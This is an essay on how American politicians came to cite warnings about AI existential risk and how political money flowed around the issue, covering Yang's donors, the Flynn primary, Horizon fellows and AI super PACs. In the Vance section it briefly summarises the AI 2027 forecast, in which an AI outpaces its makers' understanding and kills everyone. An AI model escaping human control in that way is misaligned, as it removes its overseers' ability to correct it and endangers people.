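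Besides his argument about badly chosen goals, with its paperclip factory, Bostrom argued in the book that a machine able to do AI research could improve itself, possibly very fast, and that the first one to get far ahead might become too powerful for anybody to correct. People would therefore have to work out how to control such a machine before they built it. He illustrated this with a fable about sparrows who look for an owl's egg, hoping to raise a strong helper. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, says they should first learn to tame an owl, but the others ignore him, and Bostrom leaves the story unfinished.

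Bostrom's book does not predict when superintelligence will arrive. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell stressed this in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, their 2016 reply to the AI researcher Oren Etzioni. Etzioni had surveyed experts, found that 67.5% thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away, and concluded that it was no threat in the foreseeable future. Dafoe and Russell replied that a danger more than 25 years away may still be worth preparing for, as with climate change, and that Russell was among those who had given that answer. They also cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity, possibly catastrophically. Etzioni apologised for having quoted someone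 who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented the book.

The argument had lost much of its content by the time it reached politicians. Clinton did not mention Bostrom, and her version consisted of four famous names, a superlative and a joke about films. The joke was also misleading, because Dafoe and Russell explain that a badly chosen goal is enough to make a machine dangerous, even if it never becomes conscious or malevolent. A voter who had heard only Clinton's account could reasonably object that computers don't become conscious and hate people, without knowing that Bostrom agreed.

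Bostrom was probably not the source of all these warnings. People praise books that say what they already think, and Hawking is not among the admirers Ough lists. Bostrom also spoke to some officials directly, when he briefed a United Nations committee in October 2015. But a politician in 2016 was much more likely to meet Gates or Musk than to read Bostrom's long and rather technical book, and the politicians who later cited authorities mostly cited people who had read it.

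### Musk as an authority

In July 2017 Musk said that AI posed an "existential risk for human civilization", which started a public quarrel with the more optimistic Mark Zuckerberg, according to Shen (2017). That year Musk also urged the National Governors Association to support more regulation of AI. Governors were a slightly odd choice for this request, as two governors, Josh Shapiro and Gavin Newsom, conceded in 2026 that Washington would have to act. But speaking to the association let Musk address senior politicians from both parties at once, and an extinction warning from the head of Tesla was certain to make the news.

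Four months later Megan Smith, who had been Barack Obama's chief technology officer until January, discussed the subject at a Fortune magazine event. Shen reported that Smith said the "robot apocalypse" that Hawking, "Elon and everybody" were discussing "could happen". She hoped to prevent it by involving a wider range of people in AI and thinking hard about "what values we want". Obama had been much calmer a year earlier. Smith cited Musk and Hawking and also agreed with them herself, which Clinton did not do on the radio. Her remedy might well produce fairer software, but a more diverse group of engineers would still have to solve the technical problem of making a machine follow the values they chose.

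American politicians have cited Musk on AI risk more persistently than anyone else. Ted Cruz quoted Musk's line about "summoning the demon" in 2016 and was still repeating Musk's odds of annihilation ten years later. Clinton and Andrew Yang also cited him by name. In a 2026 speech to UCLA graduates, published by his office, Congressman Brad Sherman said the pause "lasted six minutes," referring to the 2023 open letter in which Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others asked for a six-month break in AI research.

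Musk is useful to a politician because voters know him, and it is hard to call a man who builds rockets afraid of technology. He is less useful as an authority because he is an entrepreneur, not an AI researcher, and has had money in the business for most of this time, first as a funder of OpenAI and then through his own company, which he founded in the same year that he signed the letter. His investments don't make him wrong, and he had praised Bostrom's book before he helped to start OpenAI. But politicians who cite Musk are all repeating the same man's opinion.

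### Yang's sources

Yang named Musk and Hawking on his campaign website, and in April 2019 he had a short public exchange with Musk, which Foley describes in *Elon Musk and POTUS Candidate Andrew Yang Discuss A.I.'s Dangers on Twitter*. Yang began it by posting about a contest in China in which an AI system called BioMind had diagnosed brain tumours faster and more accurately than radiologists. He said such technology could do "incredible good", but that "we have to evolve quickly". Musk replied with what he considered the most likely outcomes for humanity: "Symbiosis, irrelevance (hopefully blissful) or doom."

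Musk gave no odds or advice, and Yang had been talking about a job that machines might soon do better than people. The exchange shows that Musk had noticed a candidate few voters knew. Yang could not have got the idea from it, because he had already called AI a threat to the species in March 2018.

Two other suggestions come from commenters in an online discussion of Yang's campaign. One described him as a great fan of Sam Harris, an author and podcaster who often talks about the dangers of AI, and assumed that he had heard Harris and perhaps Russell on the subject. This is plausible, but it is a guess. Another cynically suggested that a donor who had given the legal maximum had set up Yang's call with Bostrom, and that Yang had tweeted enthusiastically about it afterwards out of politeness. This commenter admitted to knowing almost nothing about Yang, but said that plenty of influential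 people would happily spend half an hour with a famous Oxford philosopher without changing their views much.

The call was in 2019, so it too came after Yang's first warnings. It may have deepened his interest, though nothing in his later debate answers suggests so. His original source is unknown. The unnamed AI expert he quoted in the March 2018 Reddit session may have influenced him earlier, but that expert was talking about weapons.

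### Biden and the Entity

*Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press article published on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed an executive order on AI, described how he had become interested in the subject. According to Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, Biden spent part of a weekend at Camp David watching *Mission: Impossible — Dead Reckoning Part One*. The villain is a rogue, sentient AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. Reed, who watched the film with him, said that if the president had not been worried about AI beforehand, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

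Reed's sentence implies that Biden was already concerned, and the dates support this. The film came out in cinemas in July 2023, but Biden had told reporters in April that AI could be dangerous. In June he had met civil society advocates in a San Francisco hotel and told them to take as long as they needed. His science advisers and his cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings. His final review of the order with his aides was scheduled for half an hour and lasted 70 minutes.

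Boak and O'Brien describe another influence more specifically. Reed said that Biden had seen fake AI pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard how a program could use a three-second recording of a voice to fake a whole conversation. According to the article, this possibility led Biden to prioritize labelling AI-generated material, and he worried about criminals phoning old people in a relative's voice. Here the reporters connect an aide's account of what the president saw to a particular part of the policy, but nobody made such a connection for the film.

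The film made a better story, however, and two days later Fortune (2023) exaggerated it, writing that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. Reed had not said that. He presumably knew that journalists would enjoy the anecdote. It made an 80-year-old president seem curious and up to date, and a Tom Cruise film is easier to write about than watermarking standards. Biden almost certainly did watch the film, since Reed was there and had no obvious reason to invent the evening, but it probably had little effect on him.

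### Vance reads a forecast

J. D. Vance is the most senior American politician to say that he has read a detailed account of how AI could escape control. In May 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," and added that he had not listened to the podcast. The interview was published as *JD Vance on his faith and Trump's most controversial policies*, and *AI #117*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the part about AI at length.

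He did not name the man or the paper. Douthat had just published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of *AI 2027*. That forecast describes month by month how an American company uses AI to speed up its own research until its staff can no longer tell what their systems are trying to do. It has two endings. In one, American leaders press on because China is close behind, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, they slow down and regain control.

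Vance brought up the paper after describing a world without cybersecurity, in which bank accounts are no longer safe and AI interferes with communications satellites. He said he was worried about "this stuff", but he had not mentioned machines that their makers couldn't control. Douthat raised that possibility, asking whether the government could manage a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of hand. Vance said he didn't know. He feared that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

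Readers who worry about AI disagreed over whether this was good news. Thezvi thought that Vance was taking the situation seriously and might accept a pause if China joined it. Others argued that the forecast had failed if Vance could read it and still see a pause mainly as a way to lose to China. Some replied that it was remarkable for a vice president to mention a pause at all, but it was Douthat who mentioned it, and Vance declined to rule it out. In *AI 2027* the same worry about China leads to disaster, so Vance may have learned it from the paper, but the worry is common in Washington and he could have picked it up there.

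His other answers suggest that the forecast did not change his priorities much. On jobs, he said that banks employ more tellers now than before the cash machine, and he expected truck drivers to sleep better and earn more. He worried more about loneliness. Young people were already dating less, he said, and a chatbot designed to hold their attention might seem more satisfying than another person, who has wants and needs of their own. He thought the Catholic Church was better equipped than the American government to provide moral leadership on AI.

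He was still talking in these terms in 2026, when he told a Christian podcaster who had asked about the end times that there is something spiritually dark about certain uses of AI (Axios, *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*). Even after his reading, he remained suspicious of companies that ask for regulation, as his "trojan horse" remark in September 2026 showed.

There is little reason to doubt that Vance read *AI 2027*. He volunteered that he had skipped the podcast, and in May 2026 he told NBC News that he had read only "bits and pieces" of Pope Leo's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, and some press coverage of it (America Magazine, 2026). A politician who wanted to look well read would have claimed more. But the NBC interview also shows that people can praise a text they know only loosely, and Douthat did not ask Vance what he thought of the argument in *AI 2027*.

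Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since tried to answer Vance's question about China. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan calls for a "verified slowdown", in which America and China could each check the other's compliance, and for AI companies to publish nearly everything except their trained models. Such a deal would remove Vance's objection if the checks worked. Kokotajlo said it was worth recommending the right policy "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

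### A bestseller in search of politicians

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues more bluntly than Bostrom did that superhuman AI would kill everybody unless people act now to contain it. According to the Kirkus review, they wrote partly for politicians and began by explaining plainly why even the engineers who build these systems often can't understand them. The book is not independent of Bostrom's. Ough describes how Yudkowsky and Bostrom met in an online community of technology enthusiasts, corresponded for years and later wrote together.

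Two former officials endorse Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on its publicity page. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on national security in the White House, calls the case "compelling" and says governments must take "collective and effective action". Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, recommends the book as a clear account of the risk. Publishers print only favourable comments, and neither man was in office at the time, but people of their standing don't usually endorse a prediction of human extinction unless they take it seriously.

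The clearest mention by a serving politician is Sherman's, in the UCLA speech. He told the graduates to "look at the title of the new bestseller" and said it argued that a self-aware AI would find humanity annoying and threatening, and get rid of it rather quickly. He did not say he had read the book, and what he took from it suited a speech he had been giving since 2000. He presented this outcome as one of two possibilities, the other being that AI might never care about anything. His summary made self-awareness and annoyance the cause of the disaster, which is closer to his own theory than to the standard argument that even an indifferent machine is dangerous.

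### Hearing it in person

By 2026 members of Congress needed books less, because they could ask the people involved. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported plans for a meeting on 16 September where Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra would brief senators of both parties. Cotra had investigated that summer's attack on Hugging Face, so she could describe an actual incident, which neither Hawking nor Bostrom had been able to do. But Sanders had again invited people who were already worried, and the briefing was private, so outsiders cannot check what the speakers said or whether anyone challenged them.

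Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, relied on the industry's own leaders. In *The Race to Stop an AI From Destroying Mankind*, a video he posted on 15 September (Schiff, 2026), he said that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned that AI could destroy humanity within a decade, and that Congress urgently had to regulate it. Altman had been on Clinton's list too, but in 2017 his main job was running Y Combinator, which backs start-ups. By 2026 his and Amodei's companies ran the most capable AI systems in the world, and the two men knew far more about those systems than any senator did. They also had more to gain or lose from the rules Schiff wanted to write.

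House members heard more disagreement at their meeting on AI that April. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether any panellist believed "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to the article reposted by the Office of Rep. Min. One answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us." Mark Beall, the lobbyist who had told another House committee about a race of "humanity against time", warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not act.

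## Donors and the 2020 candidates: campaign finance records and an argument among donors

Andrew Yang raised about $42 million for his presidential campaign, mostly in small gifts. His best-known backers in the technology industry praised his support for a basic income, and press accounts of their backing do not mention human extinction. Some people who feared that AI could destroy humanity argued online in 2019 over whether to fund him for that reason.

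### From $130,000 to $16.5 million

Yang set up his campaign committee in November 2017 and had raised about $130,000 by the end of that year, according to the federal filings collected in ProPublica's *Friends Of Andrew Yang*. The total was about $242,000 by the end of March 2018, when he told Reddit users that AI threatened the species, and roughly $650,000 by the end of that year. Donald Trump had by then raised more than $67.5 million for his re-election, according to the Center for Public Integrity, which also reported that Yang expected to get the millions he needed from supporters in the tech industry.

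Yang raised millions of dollars, much of it from small donors. Small donations surged after he appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2019, and by the end of March the campaign claimed more than 80,000 donors and an average gift of $17.92, according to the Washington Examiner's *Andrew Yang raises nearly $2M in first quarter*. The table compares the campaign's receipts for each period, from ProPublica, with the most one person could legally give for the primaries and general election combined ($5,400 in the first three rows and $5,600 in the rest).

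| Period | Receipts | One maximum gift as a share of receipts |
|---|---|---|
| November and December 2017 | $130,000 | 4.2% |
| January to March 2018 | $112,000 | 4.8% |
| April to December 2018 | $411,000 | 1.3% |
| January to March 2019 | $1.8 million | 0.31% |
| April to June 2019 | $2.8 million | 0.20% |
| July to September 2019 | $9.9 million | 0.056% |
| October to December 2019 | $16.5 million | 0.034% |
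| January 2020 | $6.8 million | 0.083% |
| February and March 2020 | $3.3 million | 0.17% |

At the end of 2019 the Yang campaign reported 400,000 donors, more than a million contributions and an average gift of $30. It added in *Andrew Yang Raises $16.5 Million in Fourth Quarter* that gifts under $200 made up over 98% of its online donations and over 75% of the money. The donor count is the campaign's own figure, but the number of contributions and the average gift are consistent with the filings. A million gifts averaging $30 come to $30 million, and the filings show about $31 million for 2019.

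### What one maximum gift could buy

The largest legal gift to Yang was $5,600, after a small increase that Covington's *FEC Increases Contribution Limits for 2019-2020* (2019) describes. Half of that amount was for the general election, which Yang did not reach. In the last quarter of 2019 he raised $16,542,147, about 2,950 times the maximum gift. His campaign raised $5,600 every 45 minutes on average that quarter, and roughly every six minutes on 31 December, its best day.

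By then, no single donor could have had much leverage over Yang. A donor who threatened to stop giving unless he talked about superintelligence would have put only 45 minutes of the campaign's income at risk. But getting a candidate's attention costs much less than changing his platform. For $2,000, a supporter could have lunch in the same room as Yang and ask him a question. A host who brought friends could raise far more, since fifty guests each giving the $2,800 limit would bring in $140,000.

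A maximum donation made up nearly 5% of Yang's quarterly receipts in early 2018, more than a hundred times its share at the end of 2019. A donor hoping to interest him in an unusual subject would therefore have had a better chance before he appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast. This makes it a little easier to believe an online commenter's suspicion that a maximum donor had arranged Yang's call with Nick Bostrom, but that was only a guess.

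A richer donor could have given millions to a super PAC supporting Yang, but this would have been awkward because, according to the Center for Public Integrity, he wanted to abolish super PACs, overturn *Citizens United* and pay for elections with public money. The super PAC also could not have planned its advertising with him, so its donors would have had to guess what he wanted.

### Lunch at Sam Altman's house

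In early November 2019 Sam Altman, who had stepped down from Y Combinator that year to concentrate on OpenAI, held a fundraising lunch for Yang at his home in San Francisco. Both men had publicly called AI a threat to humanity's existence, Yang eleven months before the lunch, so this fundraiser was more likely than any other in the 2020 campaign to turn to the subject.

Business Insider's detailed account of the event doesn't mention existential risk. Altman and Yang talked in front of the guests for half an hour, largely about basic income, which Altman had tested with a few dozen people in Oakland. "It's harder to give people free money than you think," Yang joked. He called the proposal to break up the big technology companies "a knee-jerk 20th-century approach", arguing that splitting Amazon into four would not reopen shopping malls. He preferred an "active partnership" with the companies.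 When a Google engineer asked how politicians' offices could use better technology, Yang suggested sending young people like the engineer to help.

The reporter may have left something out, and the two men may have talked privately. But Altman had already explained his support by email for Business Insider's article *San Francisco's 'Yang Gang' is having lunch at Sam Altman's house* (2019). He called himself a long-time supporter and said he was "particularly interested" in Yang's promotion of basic income and his understanding of "the coming wave of automation". He said he had given $5,600, but the FEC's data showed only $2,700. That was the old limit for one election, so he may well have made that gift before the limit rose in November 2018.

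Elon Musk's endorsement follows the same pattern. *SpaceX's Elon Musk Endorses Democratic Presidential Candidate Andrew Yang* reports that he tweeted "I support Yang" on 10 August 2019. Musk had been warning about AI for years, and Yang's website cited him as an authority on it, but the only policy Musk named was basic income, which he called "obviously needed" in another tweet. He had almost 28 million followers, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Says He Supports 2020 White House Hopeful Andrew Yang*, so his support was probably worth much more to Yang than the largest donation he could legally have made.

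### Technology workers, and Buttigieg's executives

Employees of the big technology companies gave Yang a good deal of money, but they gave other candidates more. Morning Consult's *In 2019, Big Tech Workers Favored Sanders, Warren in Democratic Primary Race* (2020) added up gifts from employees of Facebook, Amazon, Apple and Google's parent, Alphabet. In 2019, Bernie Sanders received about $492,000 and Elizabeth Warren about $422,000. In the last quarter, Yang came second with about $239,000 from 440 employees, behind Sanders with about $273,000 from 925. Yang's $239,000 was less than 1.5% of everything he raised that quarter. GeekWire found that tech workers in Washington state gave Yang $478,958 over the whole campaign, more than they gave Sanders but less than they gave Warren.

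Warren wanted to break up several of the companies these donors worked for, so not all of them were donating in line with their employers' interests. Fear of superintelligence doesn't explain the ranking either, since neither Sanders nor Warren was warning about it in 2019. Morning Consult quotes labour organisers and academics who thought the donations reflected growing unrest among tech workers over harassment, military contracts and the environment.

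Pete Buttigieg did better with tech executives. Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley CEOs Appear to Have Chosen Their 2020 Candidate* reported that Silicon Valley was giving him five times as much as it gave Joe Biden. The hosts of his fundraisers included Reed Hastings of Netflix and Matt Rogers, co-founder of the home-automation company Nest. Among his donors were the chief executive of DoorDash, the head of Facebook's cryptocurrency project and Wendy Schmidt, whose husband Eric had run Google. Mark Zuckerberg and his wife had not endorsed anyone, but Buttigieg had hired two people they recommended. Bloomberg also found that tech employees in California backed Buttigieg more than any other candidate. Morning Consult's ranking was different, but it covered only four companies, looked at the whole country and came from a later period.

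Buttigieg's supporters told Bloomberg that he was young, well educated and realistic about economics. Raphael Sonenshein, a political scientist, said they backed him because he "has not given the impression that he would threaten their interests". Buttigieg wanted regulators to be able to block or reverse mergers, but he did not promise to break up the giants. His views on AI would not have frightened these donors either, because he thought America was spending too little on it.

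In the December debate, Warren attacked Buttigieg for a dinner with $900 bottles of wine, saying that "billionaires in wine caves" should not choose the president. Buttigieg replied that a maximum donation from Warren herself would not "pollute my campaign", as KQED reported. Contribution limits partly support him, because a billionaire could give a candidate no more than the $5,600 allowed to anyone else. But Warren's complaint was about access, and a candidate who spends his evenings with executives will hear a lot about what they want. Executives who wanted to talk about existential risk would have had the chance, though nobody outside the room can tell whether any did.

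Campaign finance records show who gave but not why. Some of Yang's donors had motives that had little to do with policy. In September 2019 he promised $1,000 a month for a year to ten people in a prize draw, and raised about $1 million in three days, according to TheBlaze's *Nearly half a million people who donated to Andrew Yang's campaign*. (The headline must be wrong to call them all donors, since the campaign counted only a little over 300,000 donors in December. Most of the entrants presumably gave nothing.) The campaign attributed its record fundraising on 31 December to news that the Democratic Party would not commission more polls in the early states, which hurt Yang's chances of reaching the next debate.

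Yang's early supporters may have included people worried about AI. When the journalist Ezra Klein suggested this after the campaign, Yang agreed that "techies" were much more concerned about AI than other people. According to Klein's *Andrew Yang on 2020, UBI, and fixing government*, he then said that "the central argument of my campaign was around automation". Yang seems to have taken the question to be about jobs, and many of his donors may have thought of AI the same way.

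### The case for funding Yang

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and many of its donors fund work on existential risk. In 2019 a post on the movement's online forum, *X-risk dollars → Andrew Yang?*, proposed using some of this money to help Yang. The author called the idea speculative, and commenters criticized it fairly thoroughly. One commenter pointed out that two of the movement's largest donors, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had already given $20 million to Hillary Clinton and other Democratic efforts in late 2016.

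The author first argued that campaigning in early states is cheap. Tom Steyer, a billionaire running for the nomination, had spent $7 million on advertising there and had risen in the polls. A candidate needed 15% of the vote at an Iowa caucus to win delegates. The author thought that if Yang reached that share often enough, people would begin to take him seriously, and he would then have a decent chance of the nomination and at least an even chance against Trump. A commenter replied that Steyer had faced little competition because other campaigns knew that voters soon forget advertisements, and that most polls showed a smaller rise than the one the author relied on.

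The commenter was right. Yang spent about $26 million between October and January and left the race on 11 February 2020 without winning a delegate. Steyer spent far more and also won no delegates.

Another critic argued that if money could easily swing elections, somebody would already be spending it, and that the investor Peter Thiel, who had backed Trump early, was simply lucky. A supporter of the idea reasonably replied that a company will spend on an election only what the result is worth to the company, while an altruist counts what it is worth to everybody. Some political spending could therefore be worthwhile even if no selfish donor would do it. The critic then pointed out that this doesn't show that any particular donation is worthwhile.

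The numbers in the discussion were also too optimistic. One supporter compared giving $20 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with raising Yang's chance of becoming president by five percentage points. Yang raised $42 million in total, more than twice that sum, and won no delegates. Spending $20 million to support him would also have required either more than 3,500 people giving the legal maximum or a super PAC that he disapproved of.

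The second argument was that a president has a platform. Supporters imagined Yang inviting leading AI researchers to the White House to meet Stuart Russell, negotiating bans on autonomous weapons as practice for harder agreements, and perhaps proposing a treaty against research into artificial general intelligence (AGI). One added that in twenty years, when there might be specific proposals to make, the sitting president would be more likely to spend a weekend discussing AGI with Yang if Yang had once held the office. A sceptic answered that presidents who rejected climate science had not changed climate scientists' minds. This is true, but a president can fund research or negotiate a treaty without persuading scientists. Donors had reason to care who had the platform, since Trump used it in 2026 to call the danger a hoax.

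Supporters also said that Yang was open to the arguments, though commenters disagreed about how well he understood them. In 2021, Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, and asked whether he had thought much about alignment since his call with Bostrom. "Not as much as I'd like," Yang replied. He said he was "a little bit less concerned" about the singularity than about inequality, but agreed that even a minuscule chance of something "species-threatening" would justify spending trillions of dollars.

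He was certainly open, and by the end of the interview he was suggesting that his lobbying group, Humanity Forward, should take up AI. But he also said that he loved approval voting, meat substitutes, effective altruism and think tanks, so his agreement was not hard to win. A donor who gave him money because he was open would have got a sympathetic listener with other priorities. He named climate change and authoritarianism as the most likely ways for humanity to fail, and said he would spend a billion dollars on changing how Americans vote.

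### The case against

The main objection was that nobody had a specific policy to ask a president for. One commenter cited Tom Kalil, a former science and technology adviser to Barack Obama, to argue that caring about a topic is not enough, because the White House cannot invent the policies for you. The commenter added that Bostrom was still working out basic concepts and had not recommended any policies, and that Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Moskovitz and Tuna fund, already could not find enough good ways to spend its money. This was a fair description of the situation in 2019. Yang's proposed Department of Technology would have had no power to stop a project, which suggests that he did not know what to ask for either.

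A supporter thought it would be "very strange" to prefer candidates who had never thought about AI to one who had. Another commenter disagreed. This person wanted leaders with sophisticated views in the final years before powerful AI, but thought it would be better if governments hardly thought about AI in the decades before that, because there was little they could usefully do and whatever they did would probably do harm.

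The argument leaves out modest preparation. A government can hire people who understand the technology, or practise monitoring it, without committing itself to a bad law. The bigger mistake was about timing, because the White House needed opinions about AI in three years, not decades. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, less than halfway through Biden's term, and within a year he had signed an executive order on AI. On the other hand, Biden had shown no special interest in the subject as a candidate and acted anyway once events and his advisers pushed him, so donors did not need Yang to become president to get the government's attention.

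Some commenters worried that a promise to a donor would make matters worse. A president who was vaguely sympathetic to the cause and felt obliged to a donor might think he had to act, and do something foolish. The reply was that the donor could ask for no promises and say plainly that he wanted no immediate action. That would remove the obligation, though a president might still want to please a generous friend. The worry seems exaggerated when gifts are limited to $5,600, but more reasonable when a donor puts millions into a super PAC.

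The critics feared that AI safety would become partisan like climate change, a technical problem that had turned into a fight between liberals and conservatives. They especially disliked the idea of linking it to Yang's claim that automation was already destroying jobs, which one of them doubted. A defender answered that partisan efforts have produced plenty of major policy progress. The defender argued that a party that adopts a cause can pass laws when it has a majority and still has some tools when it doesn't, while an idea that offends nobody is easy to ignore. Even without the government's help, the defender added, philanthropists can continue to do major work, as they have on abortion and environmentalism. The defender also said that nobody refused to support candidates on other issues for fear of making those issues partisan.

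The defender was right that partisan causes win policy changes, but the next election can reverse them. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the day he returned to office. A cause like environmentalism can survive such reversals and later regain some of what it lost, but recovery may not be possible after an AI system has escaped human control.

The critics were partly right to fear that the issue would become partisan. By September 2026 Trump was calling the danger a hoax, nearly all the politicians who answered Jacob Coxon's resignation with calls for legislation were Democrats, and polls showed a party divide. But this happened without a Yang presidency, so declining to fund him did not keep the issue out of party politics. The divide is also incomplete, since Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, called for a slowdown too.

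The last major objection came from a commenter who argued that if a president declared alignment a priority, money and status would attract a hundred or a thousand times as many people to a young field with no agreed standard for good work. The commenter expected many of them to relabel their existing work, and believed the same thing had happened to nanotechnology. Its founders wanted to build things atom by atom, but once the word became fashionable, funders could not tell that project from loosely related work, which got the grants.

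This is a plausible account of how a field goes wrong, but a subject can become fashionable without a president's help. Alignment research grew quickly after ChatGPT, much of it inside AI companies, and Yang played no part in that growth. It is hard to measure how much the growth has diluted the field, because researchers still disagree about which problems are central. The commenter also wanted the field to have a hundred times more people eventually, and admitted that the benefits of involving governments might outweigh these risks if governments had something concrete to do. The objection therefore depended largely on the lack of policies, and it has weakened as people have proposed more of them.

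One commenter thought the discussion was too narrow, arguing that donors who cared only about AI should fund research and that anyone choosing a president should weigh every issue. The commenter had scored all the 2020 candidates this way and rated Yang among the best, partly because he knew about AI risk. But the other comments had persuaded the commenter that a president could do little about AI for now, and Buttigieg was moving slightly ahead in the next edition of the scores. Seven years later, Buttigieg said that AI "of course" posed a threat to humanity.

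## Grants, fellowships and super PACs: money in AI politics after 2020

In 2019, donors argued about funding Andrew Yang, but most of the money they discussed was never spent. Within three years, one man who shared their worries about AI was among the largest political donors in the country. A foundation was soon paying for AI specialists to work in Congress, and by 2026 AI companies and their investors were funding super PACs on both sides of the debate over regulation.

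### Sam Bankman-Fried and the Oregon primary

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was an effective altruist who said he had gone into finance to make money he could give away. In 2020 he gave about $5 million to groups supporting Joe Biden. For the 2022 elections he disclosed gifts of roughly $40 million, mainly to Democrats. About $27 million of that went to Protect Our Future, a super PAC that said it wanted to elect people who would prepare the country for the next pandemic.

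Bankman-Fried also worried about AI. His charitable fund listed it as a priority, and his companies invested about $500 million in Anthropic. But pandemics were much easier to campaign on, because voters had just lived through one and had never seen a dangerous AI.

Protect Our Future spent more than $10 million, its most for any candidate, on Carrick Flynn, who was running in the Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon. Flynn had studied AI policy at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford and at a think tank in Washington, and had never held office. He campaigned on preventing pandemics. A super PAC close to the party's leaders in the House added nearly $1 million, which infuriated the other candidates. Bankman-Fried gave that second group $6 million the same spring, which looks bad but doesn't prove that he traded the money for its support of Flynn.

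In May 2022 Flynn won about 18% of the vote, half the share of the winner, state legislator Andrea Salinas. Protect Our Future had spent more than $700 for each vote he received. The money made him well known, but it also made it easy for his opponents to ask why a crypto billionaire in the Bahamas cared so much about a seat in Oregon. The result is weak evidence about whether voters would accept warnings about AI, because Flynn gave them hardly any.

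FTX collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. According to prosecutors, he had used customers' money for more than $100 million in political donations, some of them in colleagues' names. One colleague, Ryan Salame, had given more than $20 million, mostly to Republicans, and pleaded guilty to a campaign finance offence. Some campaign finance records from those years therefore list the wrong donor.

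### Fellows in Congress

Congress has had few technical experts of its own since it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Outside organisations partly fill the gap by paying specialists to work in congressional offices for a year or so. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through a new non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first group of fellows.

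Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators who worked most closely with Chuck Schumer on AI, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biological threats. Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for advanced AI, had another Horizon fellow, who came directly from OpenAI.

Critics told Politico that this network was steering Congress towards speculative catastrophes and away from discrimination, fraud and the power of large companies. They also suspected that licences would benefit the leading laboratories, with which the foundation had close ties. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of its founders was married to the president of Anthropic. On this view, if most of the qualified applicants for fellowships come from circles that think about extinction, the staff who brief senators will tend to think about it too, without anyone instructing them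 to.

Horizon and its funder, Open Philanthropy, replied that the programme existed to supply expertise, not to promote a policy. Horizon said that it did not choose fellows for their opinions and that fellows answered to the offices where they worked. Open Philanthropy said that Horizon made its own decisions. Congressional offices interview and choose their own fellows, and can ignore the advice fellows give.

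Both accounts could be right, since a fellow can be honest and independent and still arrive with a particular set of concerns. The senators' later actions suggest that any tilt was modest. In May 2024 Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published a plan for AI whose most prominent request was $32 billion a year for research and development, which someone frightened of superintelligence would be unlikely to put first. Blumenthal kept coming back to the subject of jobs. The three senators were also already leading on AI before they took on fellows, and that may be why they wanted them.

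Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for a separate group of AI fellows in Congress, through a long-established scientific association. It also reported that Open Philanthropy had given the RAND Corporation, a research institute, more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biological risks, and that RAND staff had helped to draft parts of Biden's executive order on AI. RAND's role in the drafting is better evidence of influence than a list of fellows, since its advice ended up in an official text. Even so, the White House had asked for help and could have turned the advice down.

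### Leading the Future and Public First

The super PACs that appeared in 2025 had far more to spend than the few million dollars that fellowships cost. One of them, Leading the Future, launched that August with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. It says it wants one federal law on AI in place of many state laws. A journalist who later co-wrote *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) said at the time that its aim was to "throw obscene amounts of money at politicians to discourage AI regulation".

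The method came from the cryptocurrency industry. Its super PAC, Fairshake, spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections to reward allies in both parties and punish critics (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Fairshake shares a spokesman with Leading the Future, Josh Vlasto, who also helps run the latter, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*.

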